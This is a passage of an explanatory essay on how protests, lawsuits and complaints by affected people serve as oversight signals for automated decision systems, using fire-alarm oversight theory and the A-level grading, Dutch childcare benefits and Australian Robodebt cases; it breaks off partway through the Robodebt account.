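# Collective action by affected groups as an oversight signal for deployed AI

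## What does it mean to treat collective action as an oversight signal?

People affected by an automated system can discover faults in it before the organisation running it does, and sometimes they act together to make those faults known. In August 2020, because the pandemic had stopped exams, a statistical formula set the A-level grades on which British university places depend. Students and teachers protested, and within days the authorities replaced the formula's results with teachers' grades.

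The students were an affected group, meaning people whose income, benefits, work or treatment depends on a system's output, whether or not they use the system themselves. The deployer is the company or public body that uses a system on people, and it may not be the developer that built it. Collective action means coordinated action by members of an affected group or their representatives, such as a strike, protest, joint complaint or group lawsuit. An oversight signal is information that reaches someone with power over a system and suggests that the system may be causing harm.

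Under that last definition, the information has to reach someone with power, so a letter to a minister is an oversight signal, but a thousand angry messages in a private chat group are not yet one. The information also only suggests harm, because the people protesting may be wrong about the harm or about its cause. In the A-level case, ministers had asked for a spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and the formula produced one partly by tying pupils to their school's past results. How much of the unfairness came from the formula and how much from the instruction could not be determined from the marches. The same question arises in the benefit scandals in the Netherlands and Australia, gig drivers' campaigns and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023.

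### Police patrols and fire alarms

The idea that complaints can serve the purpose of inspection comes from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) responds to the common charge that the United States Congress had lost control of federal agencies because it so rarely investigated them. The paper distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings to find departures from what it wanted. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot a problem, complain about it and seek a remedy, and it acts when they do. For an automated system, a patrol would be an audit or an inspection of sampled decisions, and an alarm would be a complaint from the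 people those decisions affect.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators rationally prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take time, much of it spent examining activities that turn out to be harmless. Statutes are often vague, so a legislator reading an agency's files may not recognise a violation until somebody objects to it. A legislator also earns more thanks for fixing a constituent's grievance than for an inspection that finds nothing. These reasons explain why alarms suit legislators, but they don't show that alarms protect the public better. Alarms also shift much of the burden of monitoring from Congress to the people who have to complain.

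The theory also has a credibility problem, which *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) addressed a decade later. A legislator can learn about an agency by monitoring it directly, by asking the agency or by listening to an informed third party. Monitoring is expensive, the agency may withhold awkward facts, and the third party may distort the truth to suit its own interests. The paper's model puts policies on a line from 0 to 1 and assumes that everyone prefers whichever policy is nearer their own ideal point. Suppose a legislature has an ideal of 0.4 and the existing policy is at 0.6. The legislature should accept an agency's proposal at 0.3 and reject one at 0.9, but it cannot see which it has been offered. It can investigate for itself, which is the patrol, or listen to a group that already knows, which is the alarm. A group with an ideal of 0.2 wants the same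 verdict as the legislature in both cases and so has no reason to lie, while a group with an ideal of 0.9 wants the opposite verdict in both.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, noted that fire alarms are by definition groups with something at stake, so overseers should not believe them automatically. A report is more credible when making it requires a sacrifice, when the sender would be penalized for lying, or when the sender is known to share the overseer's goals. Economists have since built signalling models of protest on similar reasoning. Bawn added that legislators usually know what an interest group wants but are much less sure what current policy is doing. The same applies to automated systems, since regulators already know that drivers want higher pay but don't know what the pay software does to them.

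One weakness of the analogy is that the sender in the 1994 model knows exactly what the agency has proposed, while someone harmed by an automated decision usually knows the result but has to guess the rule behind it.

### Why leaving carries so little information

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people react to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit hurts a firm that depends on its customers, but it gives managers little idea of what went wrong, because people who leave seldom have any interest in explaining why. Voice is more work for everyone, but it includes people's reasons for being dissatisfied.

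When the deployer is a benefit agency, exit hardly works even as a threat. A parent cannot take her claim to another tax office. If she stops claiming, the agency saves money and may never learn why she stopped. Exit is sometimes easier on dominant platforms, where a driver may have a second app to use, but *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) points out that leaving is not feasible for rideshare drivers whose livelihoods depend on the system. Exit can even suit an organization that performs poorly. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman observed that the people running a "lazy monopoly" may want to give their most uncomfortable critics a way out.

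It is less certain whether people speak up more when they cannot leave. Hirschman can be read as predicting that they will, because they have no alternative, or that they will give up, because a monopoly that cannot lose them has no reason to listen. The political scientists Dowding and John surveyed people online about public services and found that dissatisfied people were more likely to complain, vote and take part in other collective activity, while dissatisfaction was only weakly linked to moving away. This gives modest support to the view that people affected by a state agency's AI will mainly speak up rather than leave, but the survey covered public services in general and did not show whether agencies listened.

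### What affected people know that a test can miss

The value of voice as a channel depends on whether the people using it know something the developer does not. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) examined this question using 25 collective actions between 2010 and 2020 that mentioned or involved AI, drawn from an archive of more than 300 in the technology industry. They found that workers based their claim to a say on three grounds.

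One reason to treat collective action as an oversight signal is that workers suffer the harm themselves, so they can know about problems that a company's tests miss. Food-delivery riders in China showed that their apps told them to ride against traffic on one-way streets to arrive on time. The companies' engineers described the same software as a way to cut delivery times. A test that measured only delivery time would score such a route as a success, but the rider would know that it went against traffic.

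Workers also claim a say in how others use what they have made. About 5,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to improve drone targeting. People who label training data have made the same kind of claim. One group objected when asked to tag photographs of home interiors in which people were naked or changing their clothes, because the people pictured might not have known about the camera.

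The remaining ground is the close knowledge of a system that comes from spending long hours with it, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call proximate knowledge. In one example from DeVrio and colleagues' collection, Amazon put cameras in delivery vans that used AI to penalise unsafe driving, and drivers found that the cameras also penalised them when they had done nothing wrong. Some began braking twice at junctions, once before the stop sign to avoid a penalty and again where they could see the road. This would have been hard to find in a laboratory test of the camera, because drivers behave this way only once their jobs depend on the score.

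Less of this carries over to affected groups in general than the total of 25 suggests. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan label each action with the claims behind it, often more than one. Control over one's product appears in 15 of them, subjection in 11 and close knowledge in 8. Many of the 25 are therefore protests by engineers about contracts, where the signatories would not have been the ones harmed. Only one action rests on close knowledge alone, a letter from researchers asking a publisher to drop a paper on predicting criminality from images. Some of the subjection cases also have little to do with software. In October 2020, for example, Facebook staff and contractors petitioned for hazard pay for content moderators whom the company had ordered back to the office during the pandemic, and that grievance was with management. The archive also relies on English-language news, and seven American companies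 account for 58 per cent of its actions.

Acting together can also strengthen the evidence. British Uber drivers had complained one at a time that software was dismissing them unfairly, and the company did not recognise the harm. In 2020 they took the complaint to a Dutch court, having gathered more than a thousand dismissals. Any single dismissal could be a mistake or deserved, so it helps to have enough cases to at least compare them.

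### The range of responses from below

Strikes and lawsuits are a small part of what people do about a system that harms them. DeVrio and colleagues gathered 96 documented cases containing 169 responses "from below", meaning from people with no direct power over the system's design or deployment. They sorted the responses into nine types in five categories and asked how each type deals with power. Protecting responses make the system safer for the person using it or for others, pressuring responses push whoever controls the system to change it, and strengthening responses build people's ability to protect or pressure later.

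| Category | Type of response | Strategy | Example from DeVrio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating individual harms | Working around the output | Protecting | Delivery workers in China ignore the suggested route and take shortcuts |
| Pursuing legal avenues | Lawsuits, petitions for new law | Pressuring | More than 600,000 Californians sign a privacy ballot initiative |
| Investigating further | Tests, requests for information | Strengthening | A person in Rotterdam asks what went into their welfare-fraud score |
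| Refusing legitimate engagement | Impairing the system | Protecting, pressuring | Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras |
| | Depriving it of data or labour | Protecting, pressuring | Facebook users log out for a week |
| | Confusing it | Protecting, pressuring | Uber and Lyft drivers go offline together to push fares up |
| Communicating the harm | Complaining to people with more power | Protecting, pressuring | YouTube creators appeal against lost advertising income |
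| | Publicising it | Pressuring, strengthening | Students and teachers demonstrate over A-level grades |
| | Organising with others affected | Protecting, strengthening | Content moderators in Africa form a union |

Several of these responses produce no oversight signal, and some produce a misleading one. Social workers who thought an AI tool's child-maltreatment risk scores were biased or wrong adjusted for them case by case. That protected families, but it also made the tool seem to work to anyone reviewing the final decisions. When drivers go offline together, the platform's data show a shortage of drivers but not the drivers' complaint. An overseer who waits for alarms will hear mostly from people who sued, marched or went to the press, and will miss those who coped quietly. DeVrio and colleagues' collection is skewed in the same way, since they did not look for undocumented responses.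 They also did not rate how well each type worked, so their taxonomy describes what people try without showing what succeeds.

The documented responses came largely from the communities already hit hardest, including people of color and sexual and gender minorities. These communities also had to put their experience into terms that officials and companies would accept. Everyone affected benefits if they succeed, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others (the free-rider problem).

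### Four functions and four tests

A collective action may do any of four things, and doing one does not guarantee the others. It may reveal a harm. Business owners sent the US Federal Trade Commission almost 700 reports about Yelp, believing that its software removed good reviews from businesses that did not buy advertising. The reports made the grievance clear, but only an inspection of the software could show whether the owners were right. An action may also diagnose a cause. Twitter users who suspected racial bias in how the site cropped photographs tested competing explanations and published their results. Twitter then changed how it used the cropping algorithm.

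Stopping a system is a separate result, and it is often incomplete. DeVrio and colleagues note that the A-level reversal left an "algorithmic imprint", meaning that the replacement grades still differed from those students would have received without the algorithm. Finally, an action may set terms for future use, as the Californian initiative did by leading to a privacy law, and as a union does when it bargains over how an employer may use a tool.

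Whether an overseer can rely on such actions depends on four tests. The first is timeliness, measured by the signal delay, which is the time from the first harm to when someone able to stop the system acts. The A-level protests got a result within days of the grades coming out. In the Uber case, some drivers had been dismissed two years before they sued.

A signal should also be representative of the people harmed. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) argued that when outside information reaches a political overseer unevenly, control is also uneven, and regulation becomes biased and inconsistent. Some of that unevenness is deliberate, and Bawn observed that Congress can make it easier for chosen groups to approach an agency, so who can raise an alarm depends partly on whom legislators wanted to help.

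Accuracy about the cause also matters, more so for automated systems than for most subjects of complaint, because a faulty formula needs a different remedy from a harsh law or a careless manager. Charles Cameron and Sanford Gordon (2023) studied elected officials whose voters depend on challengers and interest groups for warnings, and found that a warning's effect depends partly on whether anyone can verify it and on the sender's incentives to withhold information. Warnings from affected groups are especially hard to verify when the deployer holds the records.

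The last test is whether anyone acts on the signal. Hall and Miler (2008) wrote that political scientists had learned a great deal about the procedures that let complaints through but far less about when individual legislators choose to step in. Companies also choose whether to step in. When bereaved families criticised Amazon for automatically recommending products used in suicides, the company replied that customer safety was a top concern but continued to sell the products.

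## How did affected parents bring the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to light?

The Dutch tax office pays an allowance that helps about 583,000 households with the cost of childcare. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as frauds and demanded that they repay the allowance, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and people now often cite it as a case of an algorithm harming the public. The tax office did use an algorithm, part of which was unlawful, but the first parents to complain were not protesting about the algorithm.

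### How a small error became a large debt

Under a law that parliament passed in 2005, parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year and the tax office paid them an advance, with very little checking until later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements. The tax office could demand repayment for the previous five years, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

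Article 26 of the law said that if a revision left an amount to recover, the parent owed all of that amount. The tax office took this to mean that a parent who could not prove part of her childcare hours or of her own contribution had no right to any allowance for that year. This became known as the all-or-nothing approach. Suppose a parent received €9,000 towards a bill of €10,000 and owed the other €1,000 herself, but had proof of payment for only €700 of it. The tax office would have demanded back the whole €9,000 because of the missing €300, even if she had acted in good faith.

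The law did not require this reading. In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents whose childminding agencies had set up illegal arrangements. The State Advocate advised reducing the allowance for parents who had not paid their contribution, then assessing each case individually. The tax office chose the stricter course instead. Parliament had also ignored a warning from the Council of State, its main legal adviser, not to pass the law without a hardship clause. Parliament adopted only a narrow clause, about the effects of the assets test, and did not widen it until 2020. The Venice Commission faults both the law, for leaving officials so little discretion, and the tax office, for applying an already harsh law more harshly than it required.

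Fraud policy then brought more parents under scrutiny. In 2013 the press revealed that a criminal gang had been bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to register as residents, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home. That fraud mainly concerned housing and healthcare benefits, but ministers and parliament wanted tougher action against fraud in all benefits. The tax office set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue "facilitators", people who organise benefit fraud for others.

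### Two ways to come under suspicion

The 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest account of how the tax office chose whom to check. It describes separate routes for individual applications and for groups, which other accounts of the scandal often treat as one.

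For individual applications, the tax office used a risk-classification model from 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare location, to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. Employees then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see why the model had picked them. Descriptions differ on whether they checked the top 100 each month or every application scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. If they checked the top 100, that was about 1,200 applications a year.

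One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being a foreigner raised the score, though never enough by itself to make it high. The tax office said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The authority objected that the indicator was a poor measure of eligibility. A foreign parent with a valid residence permit may have the same right to the allowance as a Dutch parent, but the model raised the scores of foreigners whether or not they had a permit. The authority concluded that this was discrimination by nationality but did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination.

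The model did not use second nationality, although many accounts say it did. It treated a parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch. Second nationality did matter in the group investigations.

A group investigation usually began with a tip about a childcare provider, for example from the police or the municipal health service. The tip might be that a childminder's recorded hours did not add up, or that several people's accounts had logged in from the same internet address within a short time. Staff then extracted data on the parents, including any second nationality on file, and summarised it in a "quick-scan". They treated a shared nationality as a possible sign of organised fraud. Employees decided what to do next at a fortnightly meeting, relying mainly on their own experience because they had no fixed policy.

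Some searches covered far more people than the tip that prompted them. In January 2014 the tax office had information about false gift deductions by 120 to 150 people, which it had traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, it extracted data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare allowance. The tax office's own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The authority found no evidence that recording nationality had ever helped a fraud investigation.

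### How much of the harm came from the model?

A high score could delay a parent's payment and usually led to a request for documents. If the reviewer was satisfied, the tax office paid the allowance with any arrears. The authority did not count this selection as an automated decision in the legal sense, because an employee reviewed each file. Only the routine decisions that granted advances were fully automated.

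A request for documents could still lead to disaster for a parent with incomplete records, but the size of her debt came from the all-or-nothing approach, which applied however the tax office had picked her. If the tax office had chosen the same number of parents at random, fewer of them would have been foreigners, but many would have faced the same crushing debts. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents could not justify, foreigners would still have suffered unlawful discrimination through extra checks and delays, but far fewer families would have faced ruin. The authority's report does not include the number of parents checked because of the nationality indicator, so it cannot be used to calculate the model's share of the total harm.

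The software played an even smaller part in the group investigations. Employees used it to extract lists, and sometimes looked up the model's scores for parents already under suspicion. The tax office said it did not use those scores to choose which groups to investigate. The presumption of guilt came from policy, because the CAF assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good".

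### How the complaint travelled

The complaint that was eventually heard began with families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The CAF investigated the agency in a case named CAF 11, and in 2014 the tax office stopped the allowances of whole groups of its customers. The investigation found no fraud. The parents knew that their money had stopped, but not why they were under suspicion. They could complain only through a telephone call centre, and staff had apparently been under internal instructions since 2013 not to help them. Formal objections took far too long, and each case on its own looked like a dispute about paperwork.

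Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, represented many of the parents and could compare their files. As with the Uber drivers who pooled their dismissal cases, the number of cases made it harder to explain each one as a parent's own mistake. But she was easy to discount because the agency was itself under suspicion and she had a family interest in clearing it. Bawn says an overseer should be wary of alarms raised by people with this kind of stake.

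Some parents won in the district courts, and the court in Rotterdam tried a more proportionate reading of the law as early as 2013. The tax office appealed against such defeats to the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The judges may have lacked relevant information. The Venice Commission reports that the tax office appears to have withheld its general instructions from the case files, and that Dutch courts publish only about 5 per cent of their judgments. It also raises the possibility that the highest court did not know how much damage its rulings were doing. Going to court could even make things worse for other parents, because each ruling against a parent gave the tax office another reason to believe that the law required its approach.

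In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported that the tax office had treated 232 CAF 11 families too harshly. The Ombudsman recommended compensation but could not enforce the recommendation, and the tax office left the parents to apply for damages themselves. Because the report covered one investigation, it was also possible to treat the problem as a single bad case. The compensation scheme that an official advisory committee proposed in 2019 was for the CAF 11 parents.

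Case managers inside the tax office had also warned about the effects of the policy, but senior managers either did not hear the warnings or ignored them. In 2017 the tax office's chief legal adviser wrote a memo describing serious problems in the benefit system. Officials left it out of the factsheets they prepared for the responsible junior minister in 2019, and parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

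Parliament had known since September 2014 that parents were having to repay large sums, but only a few members took the matter up. The most persistent were Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in government, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party. Omtzigt had co-sponsored the amendment behind the law's narrow hardship clause. The constitution entitles a single member to information from ministers, so the two could ask questions without majority support. But the parliamentary committee that later investigated the affair found that the cabinet had misinformed parliament on several occasions. Ministers also withheld documents on the ground that they contained officials' personal opinions. Omtzigt faced political pressure as well, since people the Venice Commission interviewed said that governing parties strongly discouraged their own members from criticising the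 cabinet.

In 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported that the data protection authority was investigating whether the tax office had used second nationality to decide whose allowance to stop. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, the investigation began with complaints from the Eindhoven agency and a nursery in Almere. The agency had discovered in 2016 that the tax office was keeping parents' second nationality in an Excel file. The nursery had complained after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign background, lost their allowance. Computable, an IT magazine, reported that the authority was trying to find out whether these were isolated incidents.

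By then the authority had known of the suspicion for two years. In April 2017 an informant had told it about the Excel files and said the tax office might be using nationality to choose whom to check. A similar tip followed in July. When the authority asked about this, the tax office replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. At that time the model was using whether applicants were Dutch as a factor in its scores. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that the reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said the tax office had misled the authority several times, as Nextens reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

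Documents from another overseer helped to disprove the denial. The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into the tax office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. The authority obtained documents that the tax office had sent him and saw from them that the second nationalities were still in the system. In April 2019 its investigators went to the tax office, questioned staff and looked at the screens for themselves. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the parents' fire alarm had set off a police patrol by the authority, which had legal powers that the parents lacked. Some of the evidence was already gone, because an employee had deleted the results of searches that counted applicants by nationality, giving data protection rules as his reason.

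On 23 October 2019, after years of deciding similar cases the other way, the Council of State ruled that repayments had to be proportionate. It explained the change by saying that the number of such cases had shown how serious the consequences were, and that the case before it was "not an isolated one".

The authority published its findings in July 2020, more than three years after the first tip. The parliamentary committee's December report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the tax office, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker government. The authority decided on a fine in November 2021, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

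### Did the parents expose an algorithm?

The parents and their lawyer first exposed the enforcement: the stopped payments, the demands for full repayment and the objections that had no effect. They could do this without knowing about the model. According to the tax office, the model had not selected the Eindhoven families as a group. That account deserves some caution after the false reply of 2017, but it fits other evidence that group investigations started from tips about providers.

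Still, affected people helped expose the model. The agency and the nursery worked with parents every day and suspected early on that nationality was playing a part. They were right, although the file the agency had found contained second nationalities, which the model ignored. Investigators following up that suspicion documented a different use of nationality inside the model, which neither parents nor the employees who reviewed its selections could have seen. By contrast, the Dutch lawsuit against SyRI, another fraud-detection system, targeted the system itself.

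The order of events also helps show what the complaints achieved. The tax office removed the nationality indicator from the model in October 2018, six months before the investigators arrived, because the indicator no longer helped to predict errors when staff retrained the model. Public pressure may have had more to do with ending the use of nationality in group investigations. An employee had questioned its value in 2018, but management did not formally stop asking for it until 7 June 2019, after the authority's first visit. The clearest success for the parents was the court's rejection of the all-or-nothing approach, which had been their grievance from the start.

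### What the numbers count

Estimates of the scandal's size differ partly because they measure different things. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives one figure for extra scrutiny and another for children taken from their families, and the two are sometimes quoted as if they described the same people.

| Figure | What it counts | Caution |
|---|---|---|
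| 232 families | CAF 11 families in the Ombudsman's 2017 report | One investigation only |
| About 26,000 parents | Estimated number wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, 2012 to 2018 | An estimate, not a list of confirmed cases |
| 25,000 to 35,000 people | People the tax office labelled as acting with malice or gross negligence, 2012 to 2019, according to the Venice Commission | The label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases |
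| 11,000 people | People who faced extra scrutiny because of dual nationality, according to Dutch News | Cannot be the childcare model's selections, since it ignored second nationality |
| More than 1,600 children | Children whom social workers removed from affected families, according to Dutch News | Does not show that the scandal caused each removal |
| 1.4 million people | People with a second nationality on file in May 2018, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Counts stored data, and most were not accused of anything |

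The 94 per cent includes cases in which the tax office had not properly recorded its reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents its grounds, so it is not the share of people whom investigators proved innocent. The number of people who later applied for compensation is separate from all of these figures.

The dates vary for a similar reason. The Council of State's strict rulings on the allowance ran from 2012 to October 2019, and the CAF and the risk model both started in 2013. The period from March 2016 to October 2018 is only the time for which records prove that the model used nationality, not the length of the whole scandal.

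### Did the safeguards work?

The Venice Commission concluded that the rule-of-law mechanisms "eventually" worked, citing the reports of the Ombudsman and the parliamentary committee and the changes in the law. It also said that the reaction took much longer than it should have, that families suffered serious damage, and that people who tried to expose the problem met much resistance. The Council of Europe's press release, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), repeated the conclusion but left out those criticisms.

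The delay is a strong objection to the favourable verdict. A safeguard against wrongful debts has to work before families lose their homes, because a later apology or change in the law cannot undo the loss. The official mechanisms also depended on outsiders to prompt them. According to the Commission's own chronology, efforts by the parents' lawyers led to media coverage and to further questions from the Ombudsman and members of parliament. Without a lawyer who had many case files and a reason to persist, the same institutions might have taken even longer.

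A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, was harsher. According to Dutch News, it found that cabinet and parliament had failed, government services had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. Thousands of people were still waiting for compensation then. Two years later, the government's auditors were still examining the underlying records. The Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026) concerns a database of letters sent in bulk requests for information and the replies to them.

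## How did legal challenges expose and end Robodebt in Australia?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The software did simple arithmetic, without machine learning. As in the Netherlands, people received demands that they could often disprove only with old records. But the Dutch model only helped staff choose whom to check, while Robodebt's software calculated the debt itself, using a method the law did not allow. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first compensation settlement.

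### How averaging turned correct payments into debts

Many Australian benefits vary with what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays them. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year, or for however much of it the job lasted. Robodebt used income averaging. Its software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income in each one. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

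Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting zero earnings for each. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$800 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Averaged earnings of A$800 would reduce it to A$150, so the software would calculate an overpayment of A$350 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$4,550 in all, even though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings for the fortnights she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not offset the false debt.

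The result depends on how the employer filled in the form. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the money over the 13 fortnights she worked and got the right answer. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (Murphy, 2020) records the argument by the people who later sued that the method failed when an employer reported intermittent work as though it had lasted all year. It could also fail when someone's hours varied within one job. Averaging works for a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

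### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, officials also compared Centrelink's records with the tax office's, but a compliance officer then reviewed the cases where an overpayment looked most likely, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed that step, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who headed the tribunal that heard benefit appeals.

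Instead, the software sent the person a letter saying that the tax office's information differed from what she had told Centrelink, and asking her to confirm or correct it by a set date. If she did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips and bank statements, the software used the average and sent a second letter demanding repayment. The department usually added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", assuming the mistake was her fault. It could deduct money from her current benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors. The first rounds went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips at least five years old.

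The department had the power to ask employers and banks for the actual figures. If it had used averages only to decide whom to check, and had then asked for those figures, a wrong average would have caused inconvenience but not a debt. The software produced the false numbers, and automation let the department issue them on a scale impossible with manual checking. But treating an unanswered letter as proof was a policy choice.

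Officials also could not blame the law, though the Dutch tax office partly could. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that the rules required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with them. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left out this legal risk and falsely stated that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. These details come from Royal Commission findings quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the second settlement.

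### The warnings of 2016 and 2017

The department moved the scheme to an online platform in September 2016 and sharply expanded it. Widespread complaints about wrong debts followed within months, according to *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by a barrister who questioned witnesses for the Royal Commission. Volunteers started #NotMyDebt, a website and social media campaign that gathered people's accounts of debts they disputed and helped them challenge the demands.

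These complaints were unusually good evidence. The parents in Eindhoven had to guess why they were under suspicion, but someone with old payslips could show exactly which fortnights Centrelink had got wrong. When many people showed the same mistake, this suggested the method was at fault. Recipients could not see the legal advice from 2014, so most of the early argument was about whether the debts were accurate rather than whether they were lawful. Averaging might happen to give the right figure and still provide no legal basis for a debt.

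The government's response made complaining riskier. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, defended the scheme on television and used information about benefit recipients in the media to counter criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power and found that it discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints. Anyone thinking of speaking to a journalist had to consider that the minister might respond with details of their case. Bawn treats a complaint as more believable when it is burdensome to make, but a minister who can add to that burden can also stop people from complaining.

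Public servants also had concerns, which ministers dismissed or ignored, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The statement is political, since it comes from the party that had defeated those ministers. However, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to review and answer it.

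In January 2017 the bad publicity led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to begin an inquiry on his own initiative, another case of fire-alarm oversight triggering police-patrol oversight. The inquiry prompted the department to seek legal advice about the scheme. Greggery recounts that by 23 January one of the department's lawyers had told a senior colleague in writing that the legislation did not permit the department to calculate debts by averaging.

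The Ombudsman's report that April criticised how the department treated and communicated with people, but it did not declare averaging unlawful. According to Beach's summary, the Royal Commission later found that the report had been "procured by deception" involving the Department of Social Services. The Ombudsman had relied on the agency under inspection for information, as the Dutch data protection authority had at first. In Australia, the government could also cite the resulting published report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then.

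### Tribunal rulings that nobody could read

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. First-tier hearings were private, and the department did not attend. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, partly to protect applicants' privacy. Either side could then ask for a second review by a different division, which usually published its decisions.

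One first-tier case in March 2017 tested averaging directly. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent written arguments, but did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in evidence that she had never read the ruling.

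Other tribunal members agreed with Carney. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Roughly four in five of these decisions therefore went against the method. The department did not appeal any of the adverse rulings to the second tier, and it kept using averaging on the ground that not every tribunal member rejected it.

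The reasons were not purely legal. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Dutch tax office had appealed against its defeats, but Australia's department accepted each defeat individually and kept it private. Neither approach helped the people who had not gone to court.

Some warnings reached senior officials, but nobody acted on them. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. A government lawyer in the audience sent a summary to the head of the department, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. But the Royal Commission found that nobody had told her about the adverse tribunal rulings. A 2024 law requires the tribunal to publish significant rulings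 and report systemic problems. Kyrou thinks that, had it been in force, it would have forced the government to confront the issue by March 2017.

### How dropping a debt could stop a test case

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman with a Robodebt, sought a ruling from the Federal Court, which would have been public and much harder to ignore. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented her.

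The government's solicitors assessed her case in March. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that they rated her chance of winning as "very good", while The Mandarin quotes more guarded wording, that her case "does not appear to be hopeless". Their advice also warned of "wider legal risks" in relying solely on averaged tax data, according to the parliamentary answer in Alison Byrnes MP's *Question without notice*.

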